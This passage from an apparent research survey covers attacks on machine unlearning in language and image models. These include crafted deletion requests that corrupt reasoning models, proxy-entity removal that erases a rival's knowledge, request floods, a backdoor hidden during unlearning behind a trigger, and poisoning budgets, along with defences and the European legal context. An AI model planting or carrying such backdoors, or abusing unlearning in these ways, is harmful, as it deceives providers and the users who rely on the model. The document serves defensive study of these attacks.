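The first term makes the model worse on the forget set, the second keeps it good at everything else, and γ balances them. Most of the experiments below use gradient ascent or negative preference optimization (NPO). NPO treats the forget text as examples of answers to avoid and usually damages the model less than gradient ascent does.

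A request that contains only a name provides almost nothing for record matching to compare and no text for an attacker to tamper with. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) recommends such minimal requests partly because text supplied by users is hard to vet. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed the danger of accepting such text in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*. Their attacker writes a forgetting request that makes the model associate common words with unlearning. If "please" were one of those words, an honest user who typed "please summarise this email" might get the kind of useless answer the model should give only about forgotten topics. To counter this, Ren and colleagues add a term to the unlearning objective that confines the forgetting to its intended scope.

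### Wrong answers with convincing reasons

Large reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, describe an attack that makes the answer wrong while the steps appear to support it. In their example, a model correctly labels a text negative. After the malicious deletion, it labels the same text positive and cites the word "superior" from it as a reason. In a failed attempt, the answer changed but the reasoning still pointed to the correct one, which anyone reading it would have noticed.

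The provider in this scenario has fine-tuned a model on examples that each contain an input x, some reasoning r and an answer y. The attacker wants to choose the deletions that maximise

Σ_t 1[coherence(r_t, y_t) > β and y_t is wrong]

The sum runs over her target inputs, and β is the lowest coherence score she accepts. As in the earlier attacks, a count gives her no gradient to follow. She therefore writes a false chain of reasoning r′ and a wrong answer y′ for each target, and tries to make the unlearned model more likely to produce them:

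ℓ₁ = log P(r′ | x) + log P(y′ | x, r′)

When the reasoning is long, the few words that decide its direction have little effect on this total. A second term, ℓ₂, therefore raises the probability of a short list of influential words, such as "exciting" and "excellent" for a false positive, and lowers the probability of words that steer the reasoning in the opposite direction.

To choose the records, Chen and colleagues use a simplified form of gradient matching, which Di and colleagues used for their hidden poison, and maximise

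Σ_i ω_i (g_target · g_i)

Here g_target is the gradient of ℓ₁ + λℓ₂ over the targets, and λ sets the weight of the influential words. g_i is the loss gradient on training record i, and ω_i is 1 if the attacker deletes that record and 0 if she keeps it. Under gradient ascent, deleting a record with a large inner product pushes the model towards the false text. Each record contributes its own term to the sum, so the attacker can score the records one by one and pick those with the highest scores.

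Chen and colleagues call this an "exact unlearning attack", where "exact" means that the attacker submits genuine records unchanged. The provider still unlearns approximately. In their other version, she appends the same string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to every record in the request. She finds the string by swapping tokens, guided by gradients. Like other altered records, these would fail record matching.

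The main experiments tested two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The provider unlearned 1 to 5 per cent of the training data by gradient ascent. The attacker had 20 targets that the model had classified correctly. GPT-5-mini judged whether the new reasoning matched the new answer. Both versions beat random deletions or random strings in every trial, and larger requests worked better. At 5 per cent, one test with altered records succeeded about three times as often as random strings.

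It is hard to judge how dangerous the attack is from that ratio alone, because success rates of 15 and 5 per cent would fit it, and so would 90 and 30. Chen and colleagues plot the absolute rates but don't state them in the text. With only 20 targets, the difference between 15 and 5 per cent would be two sentences.

The researchers also tried the reverse attack, which spoils the reasoning but leaves the answer intact. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with safety examples, the reasoning's word overlap with the original text fell by 40 per cent when the provider unlearned 2 per cent of the data, and by 70 per cent when it unlearned 10 per cent. The answers stayed as close to the reference as before. They also tested Mistral-7B, an ordinary language model trained on questions about fictitious authors. Under one unlearning method, deliberately chosen deletions destroyed nearly all of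 the model's ability to answer the targeted questions, while random deletions destroyed about 38 per cent.

The white-box attacker must know the architecture and the whole training set, be able to compute gradients on the fine-tuned model itself, and have the right to delete whichever records score highest. If Chen and colleagues used all of SST-2's roughly 67,000 training sentences, 5 per cent is about 3,400.

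### The black-box version sends tweets

An attacker who doesn't know the model or its data fine-tunes a surrogate on similar public data. Chen and colleagues used Twitter posts for this, while the target model was trained on film reviews. This is a fairer test than many of the image experiments, where the attacker's data came from the same collection as the provider's.

The attack carried over well between models. Its success, measured as a share of the highest rate, was 0.85 when moving from the 1.5-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one and 0.94 in the other direction. These figures are relative, so if the highest rate were 30 per cent, 0.94 would mean a success rate of about 28 per cent.

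In the black-box version, the attacker selects her forget set from the auxiliary data, so the provider unlearns tweets that its model never trained on. A provider that checked requests against its training records would reject these tweets, although it would accept the white-box attacker's genuine records. The black-box attack therefore doesn't need the training data, but it does need a provider that unlearns whatever text it receives, like the image service that Hu and colleagues attacked.

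Ren and colleagues studied malicious unlearning attacks on language models about a year before Chen and colleagues, who write that nobody had done so before them. The earlier study did not cover reasoning models.

### Damaging a name nobody asked to remove

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no text. The attacker wants the model to lose its knowledge of a target that she has no right to have removed, such as a rival's brand. She asks the provider to remove other entities, called proxies, whose representations inside the model overlap with the target's. Removing the proxies also weakens the model's knowledge of the target.

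A neural network has to represent more things than it has dimensions, so the directions it uses for them partly overlap. Researchers call this superposition. An update that shifts one entity's representation also shifts others whose directions overlap with its own.

To measure the overlap, the attacker inserts each name into the same set of sentences and runs them through the model. At every layer she reads the internal vector at the position of the name, and averages it over the sentences. She then compares entities a and b by

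ρ_l(a, b) = cos(C_l^(−1/2) h_a, C_l^(−1/2) h_b)

where h_a and h_b are the averaged vectors at layer l, and C_l is the covariance of all the entities' vectors there. The raw vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated names would look alike. Multiplying by C_l^(−1/2), a step known as whitening, rescales the space so that this common direction no longer dominates.

Two entities count as overlapping if ρ reaches 0.9 in at least one layer, meaning their whitened vectors lie within about 26 degrees of each other. The attacker discards pairs that reach this threshold in very few layers, because the overlap may be accidental, and names that reach it in too many, because removing them would damage the model broadly and not just the target. She then takes the k remaining names with the highest peak score.

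The proxies often look unrelated to the target. The names in the medical and demographic pairs shared almost no letter sequences, so a reviewer who searched a request for near-synonyms would miss many of them. But the near-perfect overlap scores may depend heavily on how the model represents a name on its own. For 30 pairs that Li and colleagues examined closely, similarity was 0.9996 for the bare name but 0.26 when the name appeared in a question, compared with about 0.13 for pairs with no detected link.

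### How much of the target the model loses

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and covered general facts, medical terms and demographic groups such as "women". Another language model graded answers to three questions about each entity (what it is, its category and its associations) as 0, 0.5 or 1. The targets averaged 0.83 to 0.93 before unlearning. The table shows how far their scores fell when the attacker could choose proxies from 100,000 entities. The surrogates are a larger and a smaller Qwen-2.5 model. The last column shows the result of a request of the same size for random names.

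| Subject and unlearning method | Llama, white-box | Qwen, white-box | Qwen, 14B surrogate | Qwen, 3B surrogate | Qwen, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts, gradient ascent | 0.344 | 0.145 | 0.160 | 0.132 | 0.043 |
| General facts, NPO | 0.357 | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.139 | 0.055 |
| Medical terms, gradient ascent | 0.325 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.168 | 0.072 |
| Medical terms, NPO | 0.388 | 0.358 | 0.288 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
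| Demographic groups, gradient ascent | 0.569 | 0.276 | 0.243 | 0.096 | 0.063 |
| Demographic groups, NPO | 0.536 | 0.273 | 0.232 | 0.112 | 0.055 |

Targets lost an average of 0.331 across both models and unrelated entities lost 0.082, so the damage was fairly selective. The wrong answers were often fluent. For example, the attacked Llama model described Australia as a science fiction film and the military as a first-person shooter.

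For medical terms and demographic groups, the targets fell more than the proxies that the provider was trying to remove. With gradient ascent on Llama, the demographic targets fell by 0.569 and their proxies by 0.405. This might be because several proxies affect each target, but Li and colleagues don't discuss this.

The paper presents the 3B surrogate as proof that a weak stand-in is enough. On average it worked, producing a fall of 0.123, about twice that from random names and half that from the white-box attack. But for medical terms with NPO, it was hardly better than chance (0.090 compared with 0.085). The 14B surrogate came close to white-box results throughout.

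The request budget has two parts: how many entities the attacker can choose from and how many she names. On Llama, an attacker choosing from 10,000 entities found proxies for 63 demographic targets and 273 medical targets. With 100,000 entities, she found proxies for 86 and 1,069. For demographic groups, using one proxy per target lowered Llama's score by 0.117, and using sixteen lowered it by 0.417. On Qwen, using more than eight proxies per target made no further difference.

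How thoroughly the provider unlearns matters at least as much, and the attacker doesn't control it. In a separate test on Llama, the target's score fell by 0.066 when the provider made one pass of gradient ascent over the forget set, and by 0.855 when it made eight. A light update does little damage to the target but also leaves in place most of the knowledge the provider was asked to remove.

### Are the assumptions weak?

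Li and colleagues say that the attack "relies on weak assumptions". This is partly true, since the attacker plants nothing, supplies no text and needs no training data. Scoring the names takes only forward passes through the model, which use little compute compared with training, and she submits few names per target.

The main results assume an attacker who can read the model's internals and request the removal of any of 100,000 entities. Someone using a privacy request can normally ask a company to remove only one person, while an author might request the removal of a dozen books and a large manufacturer several hundred products. The experiments used pools of at least 10,000 entities, so they don't show whether an attacker who can choose from only a handful of names would find a useful proxy. They also cover only targets with enough good proxies, so a particular brand that an attacker has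 in mind may not be vulnerable.

Surrogates replace access to the model's internals only under favourable conditions. All three Qwen models come from the same developer and generation, and presumably share much of their training data. Li and colleagues report no test in which a Llama model served as a surrogate for a Qwen model. An attacker facing a company that publishes none of its models would have to rely on that kind of transfer between model families. The black-box attack also still uses the pool of 100,000 permitted names.

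The attacker therefore needs little data but a lot of permission. The attack is most realistic when the developer has published the model or a closely related one, and accepts removal requests for almost any entity without checking whether the requester is entitled to make them.

### Repairing the damage afterwards

Li and colleagues also propose a defence. The provider keeps a list of protected entities and uses the same overlap score to find those that a request puts at risk. It carries out the request, then trains the model again on the entities at risk. Because they share directions with the proxies, this repair could bring the proxies back too. The provider therefore removes the part of the repair that would do so:

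g = g_V − max(0, (g_V · g_U) / ‖g_U‖²) · g_U

g_V is the gradient for restoring the protected entities and g_U the gradient for restoring the requested ones. If the two point in similar directions, the formula subtracts their common part. Other terms in the objective keep suppressing the proxies, push the overlapping representations apart and preserve unrelated knowledge.

On Llama, the repair raised the targets' average score from 0.42 to 0.78, close to the original 0.84. It also raised the proxies from 0.40 to 0.56, and in the worst case from 0.29 to 0.59. An honest person who had asked for removal would have reason to complain, since the repair restored part of what the provider had promised to remove.

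A simpler defence is to question the model about protected entities after unlearning and repair whatever got worse. With one question per entity, this check missed 25 to 35 per cent of the targets that the overlap score had marked as vulnerable, and with three it missed 5 to 18 per cent. Some of the missed targets may not have suffered much damage, because a high score only predicts harm. When Li and colleagues used the simpler check to guide repairs, the repairs restored the targets about as well but brought back more of the proxies. Both approaches protect only what is on the provider's list, so an attacker can target something the list omits.

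### Floods of ordinary requests

An attacker who can send enough unlearning requests may not need to choose them carefully. If each request lowers a model's remaining performance by 3 per cent, 20 requests leave about 54 per cent of the original (0.97²⁰). *SoK* (2025), which uses this example, adds that the loss per request is often much greater.

In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of 300 successive unlearning requests. Their threat model includes a black-box attacker who poses as an ordinary user and sends a rapid burst of requests, which they compare to a denial-of-service attack. This attack ruins the model, whereas Marchant and colleagues' slow-down attack used up the provider's computing time.

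The requests covered invented personal details, research papers, code and harmful claims such as rumours, all of which the models had already learned. The table shows scores after 300 requests. MMLU tests general knowledge with four options per question, CommonsenseQA has five, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. FIT is Xu and colleagues' own method.

| Model | Unlearning method | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
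|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None (never learned the data) | 66.0 | 70.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 58.4 | 58.5 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | FIT | 65.6 | 70.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | None (never learned the data) | 80.0 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Gradient ascent | 45.3 | 25.1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | NPO | 72.1 | 72.5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | FIT | 79.2 | 77.3 | 74.3 |

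Gradient ascent reduced Llama to random guessing on both multiple-choice tests. By the 60th request, the model had already lost everything it was supposed to keep from the invented data. The Qwen model collapsed between 120 and 180 requests.

Damage doesn't always build up, though. When the provider combined gradient ascent with further training on the data to be kept, Llama's score on that data was near zero after 60 requests but recovered to about half its proper level by 300.

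FIT drops repeated material from new requests, picks a gentler or harsher method depending on how strongly the model responds to the text, and updates only the quarter of the layers most relevant to that text. The choice of method seems to matter most, since Llama's GSM8K score fell to 14 without it. Processing requests in batches might also help, because a single removal hardly changed the model and the problem comes from many separate updates. Batching would probably help against the slow-down attack too.

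These were ordinary requests, so an attacker needs no surrogate, gradients or knowledge of the model, only a few dozen requests that the provider grants one after another. Honest users could cause the same collapse by accident. Xu and colleagues did not test requests designed to do extra damage or to get past FIT's filter, so its good scores are better evidence of how it handles many ordinary requests than of how it withstands attacks.

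### A backdoor for whoever runs the unlearning

In *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is the party that performs the unlearning. She might take a published model, claim to have removed some copyrighted books from it and release the result. The model appears to have forgotten the books until someone starts a prompt with a trigger such as "current year: 2025".

The trigger works best at the start of the input because language models give the first few tokens far more attention than their meaning warrants, a phenomenon known as an attention sink. In the test with books, the original model scored 99.7 for reproducing the text word for word, and a model unlearned without the backdoor scored 0. The backdoored model scored 0.02 without the trigger and 90.7 with it.

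This attacker needs white-box access to the data, the model and the unlearning objective, and must control or tamper with the unlearning. A user who can only submit deletion requests can't carry out the attack. It threatens people who download a model because someone says it has unlearned something. Blocking attention to the first eight tokens cut word-for-word recovery to 0.14, but the model still answered questions about the books better with the trigger than without it.

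## What services in operation allow an attacker to do

Alam and colleagues assume a service that trains on data from the public and removes a user's records from the deployed model on request. Nearly all the attacks described so far need a similar service. A search of companies' public pages and regulators' documents from 2025 and 2026 found no major AI provider that says it changes a deployed model in response to one person's request.

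### What the large providers do instead

When a user deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days and doesn't use it to train future models, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. But the conversation stays in any training run already using it and in any model already trained on it.

If someone's details reached the training data through a public website, Anthropic asks her for information such as the prompt and a screenshot of the answer that contains her data, then considers the case under local law. Anthropic has limited ability to find one person's data in its training material because it doesn't link that material to individuals.

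OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lets anyone ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. The company doesn't explain how it does this. A filter seems most likely, since OpenAI (2025) describes the option as removing personal data "from model outputs". ChatGPT can also find the same information through a web search, which unlearning would not prevent.

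Users of Google's Gemini can delete their chats at any time, but Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) makes an exception for chats that human reviewers have seen. Google disconnects those from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years.

*Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), gives the clearest account of Meta's practice. Meta planned to train on the public posts of adult European Facebook and Instagram users from 27 May 2025. A user can object without giving reasons, and Meta then leaves her posts out of future training. The authority adds that no current technology can remove the influence of posts Meta has already used. This is too strong as a general claim, since a provider can always retrain without the data, but it describes what a Meta user can expect.

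An output filter leaves the parameters alone, so it gives attacks on unlearning nothing to work with.

Exclusion from future training amounts to exact unlearning with a long delay. Suppose an attacker plants poison and camouflage in the data for one model, then withdraws the camouflage before training starts on the next. The next model learns from the poison alone, just as it would after retraining. But the camouflage gains her almost nothing over planting the poison by itself, because the provider will presumably check the new model before releasing it too, and this time the backdoor is active.

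### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to erasure. A person can have an organisation erase her personal data without undue delay if, for example, the organisation no longer needs the data, she withdraws the consent it relied on, she successfully objects to the data's use, or the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The exceptions include freedom of expression, legal duties and some research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, counts the right to erasure among the GDPR rights that people exercise most often.

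The right to erasure covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Researchers mostly tested their attacks on pictures of animals, digits and traffic signs. A photograph of a deer might count as the uploader's personal data while it is linked to her account. Once the provider has removed that link, she would struggle to argue that the picture is about her.

Article 17 doesn't mention trained models. At the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB (2024) issued an opinion on when a model counts as anonymous. If it does, people can exercise their rights only on the training data. The French regulator, the CNIL, states in its guidance *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous, because they can provide information about real people.

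For such models, the CNIL considers retraining the most effective response. The provider can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. It normally has one month to respond, and two more if the requests are complex or numerous. If the next training run falls after that deadline, the provider can filter the model's outputs in the meantime. If retraining would be disproportionate, it can use filters instead.

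Cost affects what the CNIL expects a developer to do about personal data in a model. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase her from a large language model, and the developer can in principle refuse because retraining is expensive. In another, a model built for insurance companies reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the organisation must in principle offer a solution.

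The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, also concede that deleting personal data from a trained model isn't easy. If sensitive data such as health information appears in a system's answers, the Board expects the operator to act immediately, for instance by strengthening its filters or restricting certain prompts. It mentions unlearning as a longer-term option, which could become an alternative to filters or retraining if algorithms can one day guarantee that specific data is deleted.

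Better unlearning methods could therefore create the services that these attacks assume. The CNIL warns providers that they may later have to grant requests they can refuse today.

Small models may already be closer to that point. An app that retrains a modest image classifier every night on its users' photographs carries out any deletion by the next morning, without a special algorithm. This is probably the most realistic setting for a camouflage attack, because retraining completes the attack and few companies would scan for backdoors every night. The CNIL also says that people can exercise their rights directly on model parameters that explicitly contain training data, as in support vector machines and certain clustering methods. Marchant and colleagues suspected that a fast deletion method for clustering was open to their slow-down attack.

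### Getting records into the training data

An attacker can try to get text into a large language model's training data by publishing it on the web or by talking to a chatbot that learns from its users. Text from the web has to pass several filters. OpenAI excludes personal-data aggregators and sites known for spam, removes duplicate content, and uses a separate model to mask personal information.

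The source filter may reject a website that the attacker set up for the attack. Removing duplicates hinders attacks that repeat the same trigger or plant many similar copies. Masking could delete the name or email address in a planted text, and with it her best evidence that the text is about her. OpenAI doesn't publish how much gets through, so it is hard to say how strong these obstacles are.

The EDPB's draft would make planting data even harder. It recommends using official, well-maintained sources, such as government registers, and randomly checking the collected data for accuracy. Under the draft, developers should also exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, but this would not exclude an attacker's site, because the attacker would not object to scraping.

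Providers also restrict which chats they train on. Anthropic mainly uses chats from users who have allowed it, though it also uses feedback and some chats flagged for safety review. OpenAI doesn't by default train on data from its business products or its API. Sending thousands of poisoned messages through the API with a script would therefore achieve nothing, and the attacker would have to use consumer accounts.

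The attacker may not control the labels either. Google's reviewers read a subset of chats, judge the answers and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve its models. The reviewer supplies the correct answer, much as a labelling company would for images, so an attack that depends on wrong labels would have to fool the reviewer.

A real attacker doesn't know exactly which records the model learned from, as the researcher does in most experiments, but European law might help her find out. The right of access lets people ask for a copy of their personal data, and the CNIL recommends that developers include the annotations and metadata. If the developer can identify her records, she could learn whether they are in the training data and what labels they carry. She could also ask the developer to correct a label, which the CNIL gives as an example of the right to rectification. That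 request is more limited than the pixel changes that Qian and colleagues disguised as corrections.

The EDPB also considers it good practice to publish a searchable list of the addresses of scraped pages, with the date or period of collection. An attacker who had put poison on her own website could then check whether the page had been scraped. The list is meant to help people exercise their rights, but it would be difficult to keep attackers from using it too.

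### Showing that a record is hers

Liu and colleagues distinguish three roles in an unlearning service: contributing data, requesting deletions and using the finished model. An attacker generally becomes stronger with each role she holds, and in Alam and colleagues' scenario she holds all three. The large providers weaken the connection between contributing data and requesting deletions by stripping identities from chats before training on them.

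OpenAI says it separates conversations from user accounts and filters out identifying information. It deletes a cleared chat within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and unlinked it from the account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. So an attacker could delete a camouflage chat from her history and still leave its text in the training data. She has the same problem with Google's reviewed chats.

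Anthropic also removes the user ID from chats before using them, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. It promises not to train future models on deleted chats, but it may keep de-identified data in its training pipelines for up to five years. It isn't clear how Anthropic applies a deletion to a chat once it has removed the user ID. Anthropic describes the process of acting on requests about its training data as complex.

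The law supports these practices. If a developer doesn't need to identify the people in its data, it doesn't have to collect or keep extra information just so that those people can exercise their rights. The CNIL adds that a developer that can't identify them doesn't have to keep the training data for possible retraining either. Record matching needs this information, so a developer that follows the principle of data minimisation may have nothing to check a request against.

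The person can supply the missing information, for example a picture, a username or the address of a web page. Under the CNIL's guidance, the developer may demand proof that the data are hers only if it has reasonable doubts. This leniency could favour an attacker. She may have better evidence than an honest person, because she created the username or web page for the attack, while an honest person rarely owns the sites that mention her.

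OpenAI is stricter and asks for proof of identity, such as a government ID, links to chats that show the data, and detailed reasons for removing the data. It accepts requests from authorised representatives but may ask for documents. Fifty invented identities would be of little use against these checks. OpenAI can also refuse a genuine request if it decides that the public interest outweighs it.

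Other people's records are harder to remove. An objection at Meta doesn't cover photographs of the user on somebody else's account, so she has to ask the other person to object or request the content's removal. The attack by Zhao, Qian and colleagues would face this obstacle from the start, because it deletes a target's 100 nearest neighbours.

### Accounts, batches and the next model

Limits on accounts are looser than the checks on identity. OpenAI lets one phone number verify the first API key for up to three accounts, though it doesn't train on API chats by default. Someone who deletes a ChatGPT account can usually reuse the phone number for a new one after 30 days. These limits slow down an attacker who wants hundreds of accounts from one phone, but a camouflage attack may need only two, one for the poison and one for the camouflage.

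Meta's objection form would suit such an attacker well. A user with several accounts must object for each one separately unless she has linked them. An attacker could therefore post the poison from one account and the camouflage from another, unlinked one, then withdraw all the camouflage with one form, without naming individual pictures. The form affects only future training, however, so the attack would again depend on a new model, which the provider checks before release.

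Individual requests take more work. The least demanding version of ReVeil on CIFAR-10 required deleting 2,500 records. If each needed its own request and took a member of staff ten minutes, the provider would need more than 400 hours. The provider would also be more likely to notice the pattern, and the GDPR lets organisations refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. An attacker who could have a whole account's data removed at once would avoid these problems.

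The CNIL suggests periodic retraining. This is a form of batching, so it would weaken the slow-down attack and floods of small requests, but not camouflage attacks.

Waiting is a bigger problem for attacks that calculate the effect of a deletion on a particular model. Suppose the attacker downloads or copies the parameters in January and submits her request in February. The provider could take until May to answer a complex request. By then it may have trained the model on new data or replaced it with another architecture, so the parameters she used for her calculations would no longer be in use.

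Automatic deletion could also remove an attacker's poison chats before the next model's training begins. Gemini deletes saved activity after 18 months by default, unless a reviewer has read it, although users can choose 36 months or turn automatic deletion off.

### Does a larger training set dilute the poison?

In the image experiments, poisoning rates ranged from less than 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, gives a reason to doubt that language models need similar shares. If they did, almost no attacker could plant enough text.

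They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Some of the training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random words, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it was unreliable.

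For the largest model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent. One person could write or generate 250 documents in an afternoon. Di and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment used a poisoning rate of 0.6 per cent, which for 260 billion tokens would be about 1.6 billion tokens, or more than 900,000 documents of this length. The percentages from the image experiments therefore don't reliably indicate how many records an attacker needs at a larger scale.

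But the study didn't test camouflage or deletion. Its backdoors were active as soon as training ended, so it doesn't estimate how many camouflage documents would keep a backdoor hidden until a deletion request. If language models needed five camouflage samples for each poison sample, as in ReVeil, the attacker would have to plant and later remove 1,250 more documents. The true number could be much smaller or larger, and it might grow with the training set even if the number of poison samples doesn't.

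The researchers also put the poison directly into the training data. Their results don't measure how many documents would survive a provider's filters or the later stages of training that turn a language model into a chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code might need more examples. The largest model in the study was small compared with the leading models of 2026.

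If anything, the finding makes deletion attacks less attractive against large language models. An attacker who can plant a working backdoor with 250 documents has little reason to add camouflage and then rely on a provider that probably won't unlearn the camouflage.

### Where access comes with the service

Most providers withhold their models' parameters, but some developers publish them, which makes white-box access easy for an attacker to get. Meta, for example, has released versions of its Llama language models for download, and the Hamburg authority lists Llama among the models that Meta intended to train on its users' public posts.

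Publishing a model makes deletion less effective, though, because thousands of people may hold copies that the developer can't change. The CNIL advises developers to give users an updated model after retraining, if necessary with a contract that requires them to use a recent version, and to encourage them to delete older ones. An attack through deletion reaches only users who switch to the updated model. The attack also ends up in a model that anyone can download, scan and compare with the previous version.

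When a training set is public, an attacker can search it for her own records, find the records most similar to a target, and train a surrogate on the same data as the provider. Many of the strongest experimental results depended on this access. The CNIL mentions Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with a searchable index, as an example of how developers could make scraped text easier to navigate.

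Deletions from a shared dataset can also spread. The GDPR requires an organisation that erases personal data to tell the data's recipients, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL recommends that dataset licences oblige reusers to apply such changes. One successful request could therefore remove the camouflage from several developers' copies, and any new model trained on the updated data would be exposed to the poison without the camouflage. The attacker would still have to get the backdoor past each developer's checks.

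Federated learning provides the most access by design, because every participant receives the shared model in each round. The server usually combines the changes that participants return as a weighted average:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + Σ_k (n_k / n) Δ_k

Here θ_t is the shared model in round t, Δ_k is the change from participant k, n_k is the number of records that participant used, and n is the total. A participant's influence depends on their share of the data. In a network of five equally large hospitals, each has a weight of 20 per cent, far more than a single user would typically have in a public service. A malicious hospital could multiply its change by five to cancel the weighting, unless the server limits the size of the changes it accepts.

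The server never sees the underlying records, so it can't filter them, look for duplicates or match them against a deletion request. It can inspect only the changes that participants return. This didn't stop Ye and colleagues' federated attack, which more than halved a digit classifier's accuracy even though the server screened for duplicates. Retraining without the attacker's contributions avoided the damage, but in a real network the other participants would have to repeat their work. A backdoor hidden with camouflage, as in *BadFU*, also depends on records that the server can't see.

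Handwritten digits are an easy test, and these experiments leave out protections that real networks have. Hospitals that train a model together usually know each other and sign contracts, so an attacker would have to be a dishonest member or have broken into a member's systems. Joining anonymously is much easier in a network of millions of phones, but each phone has very little influence on the model.

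No one seems to have publicly reported an attack on a working service, federated or otherwise, through deletion requests. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a provider that retrained a model and later found that it mishandled a few inputs might attribute the mistakes to ordinary error, especially if it had already deleted the records needed to explain them.
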